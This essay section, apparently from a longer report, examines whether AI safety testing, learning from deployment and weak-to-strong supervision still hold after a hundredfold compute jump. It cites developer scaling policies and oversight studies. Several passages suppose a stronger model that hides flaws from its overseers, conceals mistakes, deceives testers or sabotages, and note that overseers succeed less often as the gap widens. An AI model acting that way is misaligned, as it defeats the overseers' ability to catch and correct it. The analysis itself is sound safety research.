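The sixth premise is that safety methods need small steps. If so, what a developer learned from making one model safe would fail, or could no longer be trusted, on a model trained with 100 times the compute. Most safety methods rely on the previous model in some way, but some would lose much less of their effectiveness than others if a developer skipped a generation.

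### Tests at fixed intervals of compute

In 2023 and 2024, three leading developers tied their tests for dangerous abilities to increases in compute. Anthropic (2023) promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test them every three months to catch gains from post-training and better tools. OpenAI (2023) published a plan in December to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of post-training.

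These intervals were meant to keep developers from passing a dangerous level of ability before noticing. That could easily happen, because developers train models in a few discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time. Anthropic therefore aimed for tests that would give a warning when a model had one sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. If a model just missed triggering the warning, the next test would come at four times the compute, and reaching the dangerous level would still take at least 1.5 times as much compute as that.

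Suppose a developer tests its old model, which falls just short of the warning level, and then tests nothing until it has finished a model with 100 times the compute. The danger could begin at little more than six times the old model's compute, so the new model could have almost 17 times the compute at which the danger begins.

All three developers have since changed their rules.

| Developer | Early interval | Tests due within a hundredfold step | Later approach |
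|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times | 3 | Regular public reports on risk (2026) |
| OpenAI | 2 times | 6 | Tests before deployment, and earlier if forecasts justify them (2025) |
| Google | 6 times | 2 | Tests before a new model's first external release, and lighter checks on later versions (2026) |

Compute had become a worse guide to ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. Its section on which models to test no longer mentions a twofold increase. OpenAI will test a checkpoint during development if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A company's forecasts are probably least reliable when it is making its biggest jump yet.

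In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that by 2024 it had tests in one area that it hadn't designed around its sixfold buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from danger. It relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need proper predictions in the future. A hundredfold jump would require them.

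The testers had also failed to get the models to perform at their best. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that this shortfall was significant but didn't matter because the models were far enough below the thresholds. A developer making a hundredfold jump couldn't count on its new model being that far below them.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around Risk Reports, which explain how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the company's safeguards fit together. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary, these reports come three to six months apart. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

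One of the thresholds in the new policy does concern the speed of progress. Anthropic would take it as a danger sign if progress became twice as fast, for example if effective compute grew 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. But this counts only if AI doing the research is a plausible cause. A hundredfold jump made with saved chips would be at least as abrupt and wouldn't count. (The finished model would meet a separate condition if it could replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.)

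As written, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) seems best suited to a skip. Google may test more often, or set its alarms to trigger earlier, if progress is too fast for its safety buffer. A plan to use 100 times the compute would be an obvious reason to do both. But the clearest deadline for a full assessment is the model's first external release, which may never happen if Google only uses the model internally.

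### Testing the model while it trains

The developer can test checkpoints during the run, which is the main reply to the worry about missed tests. Suppose the hundredfold run takes 100 days at constant speed. The model passes its predecessor's compute at the end of the first day, and the developer can test it each time its compute quadruples.

| Compute relative to the predecessor | Day of the run | Time until the next test or the end | Time for the same growth on the usual trend |
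|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 1 | 3 days | 6 months |
| 4 times | 4 | 12 days | 6 months |
| 16 times | 16 | 48 days | 6 months |
| 64 times | 64 | 36 days | 2 months |

(The last column assumes that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.)

So the developer can run all three tests that Anthropic's old rule called for. Under the scaling law used earlier for checkpoints, the large model matches its predecessor around day 3, and the later tests move to days 7, 20 and 65. Anthropic did intend to test this way, and *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes mid-training tests for any model that reached four times the compute of the last one tested.

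The harder problem is that the developer has little time to respond. In the simple schedule, suppose the checkpoint from day 4 just misses the warning level and the one from day 16 exceeds it. With a sixfold buffer, the danger could begin at 24 times the predecessor's compute, which the model reaches on day 24. The developer then has eight days to understand the result and strengthen its safeguards. On the usual trend, the same growth would take eight weeks. If the warning comes on day 4, the developer could have as little as two days.

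Anthropic found even three months a tight schedule. It completed one round of tests three days late and then extended the interval to six months so that its teams wouldn't have to rush. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI relies partly on automated tests, which are much quicker, but it checks their results with slower methods such as expert testing and laboratory studies.

The developer can stop training while it investigates, but during a 100-day run, idle chips cost $200 million a day. Using fewer chips and spreading the run over nearly nine months gives testers 2.6 times as long at each stage and makes each idle day cheaper, so a developer worried about safety has a reason to prefer the slower run.

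Stopping may also lead to a longer delay. In 2023, Anthropic had defined tests only for the next level of danger and promised to define tests for the following level before training went any further. A hundredfold run might pass through both levels within weeks. If Anthropic found that a checkpoint had already passed the next level, it would lock down access to the model and consider deleting it. Deleting it on day 16 of this run would throw away $3.2 billion of training.

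In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became too capable for its security measures. Its 2026 policy separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. In a later revision, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause when it sees fit. Checkpoint tests protect people only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result after spending billions of dollars.

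An unfinished model may also seem less capable than it is, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that abilities may not grow in step with compute during training. The company planned to do some post-training before each test, and thought it might eventually have to do all of it. It did not estimate how large the error would be, but its sixfold buffer, with tests at fourfold intervals, could absorb an error of only 1.5 times in effective compute. The reasoning methods of 2024 improved models about as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute, so a team that tested a checkpoint without them could underestimate its dangerous abilities by far more than the buffer allows.

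The timetable gets much tighter if the developer has waited 2.9 years between models, because better algorithms would by then have raised the jump in effective compute from 100-fold to about 2,300-fold. If those gains applied evenly throughout training, the new model would match the old one's effective compute in about an hour and pass 64 times that amount before the end of day 3.

The developer can avoid this cheaply by first using its new methods to train a model with the same 10²⁶ operations as the old one, for about $200 million. That model would have about 23 times the old one's effective compute, and the testers could study it for as long as they liked before the large run began. The remaining increase would then be only the hundredfold one that comes from the chips.

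### Learning from release

Testers find the problems they think to look for. Developers learn about many other problems when people start using a model, and they lose that source of information when they skip a generation.

OpenAI's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company came to rely on small steps. OpenAI used to think of AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now thinks of the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

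The two views lead to opposite ideas of caution. If AGI arrives suddenly, a developer can only practice for it, by handling weak systems more carefully than their apparent abilities warrant. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019. If AGI arrives gradually, the developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing a model helps with safety. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It teaches the company about misuse and gives society time to adapt.

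Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's account of GPT-2. OpenAI had released a partial version of the model, then the full model months later (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder reports his view that this staged release was already an example of iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed the caution given what people knew at the time. If he is right, releasing smaller versions first allowed OpenAI to be careful while also learning from use. That approach is the opposite of skipping a generation.

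Gradual progress is partly the developer's choice, though OpenAI treats it as a fact about how AI develops. A company that goes from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations without a release in between creates a gap between its own models, even if the underlying technology improves smoothly. By OpenAI's reasoning, this company should treat its next model with the kind of caution OpenAI once applied to GPT-2.

The company would still learn from people using the old model, and it would have longer to do so. But some faults appear only in a more capable model. Suppose the intermediate model would do something dangerous in one of every million conversations. Fifty testers who each had 1,000 conversations with it would have about a 5% chance of seeing this even once. In ten million conversations with the public, it would happen about ten times. If the company never builds that model, it can't see the fault until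 it builds the hundredfold one, where the fault may be more common and do more damage.

OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are useful but "not definitive" for later ones, and says it is open to being wrong about how progress will unfold. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argues that this kind of learning fails in a more basic way, because a company that waits for visible harm before responding to exponential progress will inevitably respond too late. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2023 framework, says that learning from deployment has big advantages, but that its biggest danger is failing to anticipate what is coming exactly when something discontinuous happens.

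OpenAI has never promised to release everything. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it warned that the balance between the benefits and harms of release could shift, and that it would then change its plans significantly. It has since suggested giving risky models only to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI would still learn something from these limited releases, but it would learn less about the most dangerous models, where the lessons are probably most valuable. In a more recent essay, OpenAI expects the systems of the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as earlier ones, if AI development stays on its current path. If so, the company will learn less from each release about the next model, even if it doesn't skip a generation.

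### Supervision by the previous model

Developers increasingly use one model to help train and check the next, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. This works best when the supervising model isn't too far behind the new one. In its 2025 post, OpenAI suggests that keeping the training signal, such as the model that scores answers, strong relative to the model being trained may be one way to improve safety. After an ordinary step, the supervisor was trained with a tenth as much compute as the new model, compared with a hundredth after a skip.

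In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a weak model supervises a strong one. They first trained a small model on a task using correct answers. They then had it label new examples and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct answers instead. If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 72% with the small model's labels and 80% with correct answers, then the weak supervision has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%.

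The large models usually did better than their supervisors because they already had much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mostly had to bring it out. On language tasks, a roughly GPT-2-level supervisor could train GPT-4 to perform close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the researchers encouraged GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels.

Based on compute figures for the early GPT series, those two models differed by about 10,000-fold in compute. A 100-fold gap is therefore well within the range the researchers tested, which is evidence against the idea that supervision collapses after one skipped generation.

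Results on other tasks were worse. On chess puzzles, students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, and for any given supervisor, the share recovered fell as the student got larger. On predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the student typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap, even when the supervisor wasn't much weaker. This last result is worrying because developers use this kind of prediction to train models to behave well.

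Even if weak supervision recovers the same share of the gap after a skip, the new model loses more. If that share is half, a supervisor that is 10 points behind leaves the new model 5 points short, and one that is 20 points behind leaves it 10 points short. If the points measure how reliably the model avoids sabotage, the extra shortfall may be more than a developer can safely accept.

On the chess puzzles, the researchers got better results with a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. Skipping a generation removes a link from this chain, but the developer can replace it with checkpoints. It could save copies of the hundredfold model at 4, 16 and 64 times its predecessor's compute, post-train the weakest first, and use each one to supervise the next. These last two steps could even wait until pre-training has ended, as long as the developer kept the finished model locked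 away in the meantime. The extra post-training would cost money and delay the release, and an early mistake might pass along the whole chain.

The smaller supervisor also takes less compute to run. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute has about a tenth as many parameters, so ten copies of it use about as much compute as one copy of the new model. The copies could check the new model's work from several angles or spend longer on it. This helps only with errors the supervisor could find given enough time.

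In a 2025 study, Joshua Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model. They measured each side's strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points higher should score about 10 out of 11. They calculated that, even with a chain of models in between, overseers facing a model 400 points stronger would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 14% of the time in three other games, including one about finding a flaw the stronger model had hidden in code. The chances fell further as the gap grew. An Elo gap doesn't convert neatly into a compute ratio, so we can't use these figures to predict how a hundredfold skip would turn out.

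The two studies differ mainly in whether the stronger model is working against its supervisor. The large models in Burns and colleagues' study weren't trying to deceive anyone. A supervisor with a hundredth of the new model's compute may be good enough if the new model is cooperative and only needs to be told what people want. The size of the compute gap matters much more if the model has learned to hide its mistakes.

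### Previewing the next model

Another proposal is to preview the next model by letting the current one reason for much longer. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and generally do better when they write more. If 100 times as much reasoning improves a model about as much as 100 times as much training compute, the developer could see roughly what the next model could do before training it.

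The preview would cost far less than the $2 billion intermediate model. If an ordinary answer costs 10 cents, one with 100 times the thinking costs $10, and a test of 10,000 questions costs $100,000. The preview would also let developers first encounter a dangerous ability in a model they know well and have already trained to behave, rather than in a new model straight out of pre-training, possibly along with several other new abilities.

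Whether 100 times the thinking time is enough depends on how much thinking time improves a model's score compared with training compute. Suppose the score equals a × log(training compute) + b × log(thinking time), where a and b measure how much each one helps. To match a hundredfold increase in training compute, thinking time has to grow by a factor of 100 raised to the power a/b. If the two help equally, that factor is 100. If thinking time helps half as much, the factor is 10,000, and the test of 10,000 questions costs $10 million. If it helps a third as much, the factor is a million and the test costs $1 billion, which is half the price of the model that the extra thinking time was supposed to replace.

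The formula also can't hold indefinitely. GPT-2 would presumably fail at difficult competition mathematics no matter how long it ran. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If its chance per attempt is one in a million, 100 attempts give it only about a 0.01% chance. Someone still has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check or an attack on a test server, but much harder for a business strategy or a plan to manipulate voters.

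The next model will also be able to think for longer. Giving the current model 100 times the usual amount of thinking previews, at best, what the next model can do with the usual amount. To preview the next model with 100 times the usual thinking, the developer would have to give the current one 10,000 times as much, even if extra thinking is as useful as extra training.

A preview is much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If the current model designs a dangerous weapon after a very long time, the developer should expect the hundredfold model to do it quickly, but if the current model fails, the new one may still succeed. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly treats the result of any one ordinary test as a lower bound on what people might get a model to do.

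A preview also doesn't show how the new model will behave, because the preview relies on the old model's habits and safety training. A developer might learn that the next model will be able to deceive its testers without learning whether it will try to.

### Research and warnings

In *takes on takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Leo Gao lists his reasons for worrying about sudden jumps. His main reason is that methods for making AI safe may stop working after a jump, or work much less well. Research done before the jump may not carry over, because the later systems are different in some important way, and earlier success may give people a false sense of security. Methods in which AI supervises slightly smarter AI need small steps. People would also find it harder to tell that the most dangerous period was near, and to agree to slow down. There may also be little time between a warning and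 a catastrophe. Gao thinks the list covers about 90% of what he cares about in debates over takeoff speed, and the first reason makes up most of that.

He also considers the possibility that the system that causes the catastrophe comes before any convincing warning. A skipped generation makes this more likely. In an ordinary series, people would see the model trained with 10²⁷ operations about a year and a half before the one trained with 10²⁸. In the 100-day run, the first system to reach 10²⁷ operations is a checkpoint that only the developer can see, and it appears on day 10, 90 days before the run ends. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, so 90 days might be long enough for a company to fix a known security fault, but it is hardly long enough for governments to negotiate a slowdown.

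Whether the skipped model would have helped researchers depends on what causes the jump. Gao describes three possibilities. In the first, somebody discovers a new technique that changes everything. Researchers would have learned little about that technique from an intermediate model built the old way, so they lose little by skipping it. Even a small trial model built with the new technique would be far more useful.

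In his second scenario, a different kind of thinking starts to work once models are large enough. Researchers can't easily prepare for this, because many ideas fail at small scale and they don't know which one will work with more compute. An intermediate model helps only if it is large enough for the change to have happened. If the change comes between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, researchers could have first studied the new kind of thinking in the skipped model, without time pressure. If it comes later, the skipped model would have made the old methods look safe, and people might have trusted them too much.

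In the third, the model thinks much as it did before, but once it does enough of that thinking, the effects are very different. Gao expects some safety methods to break here too, but he thinks some properties of the model might stay the same on both sides of the threshold. Researchers could look for those properties in existing models and build safety methods on them. These methods would have the best chance of still working after a hundredfold jump.

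OpenAI hopes to find safety methods that get stronger as models become more capable. For example, it has used o1's reasoning abilities to improve that model's own safety training. If this continued to work, a hundredfold model might be easier to make safe than its predecessor. The company says it believes greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but calls this "not yet proven". The safest way to find out would be to try such methods on a series of models, each a little more capable than the last.
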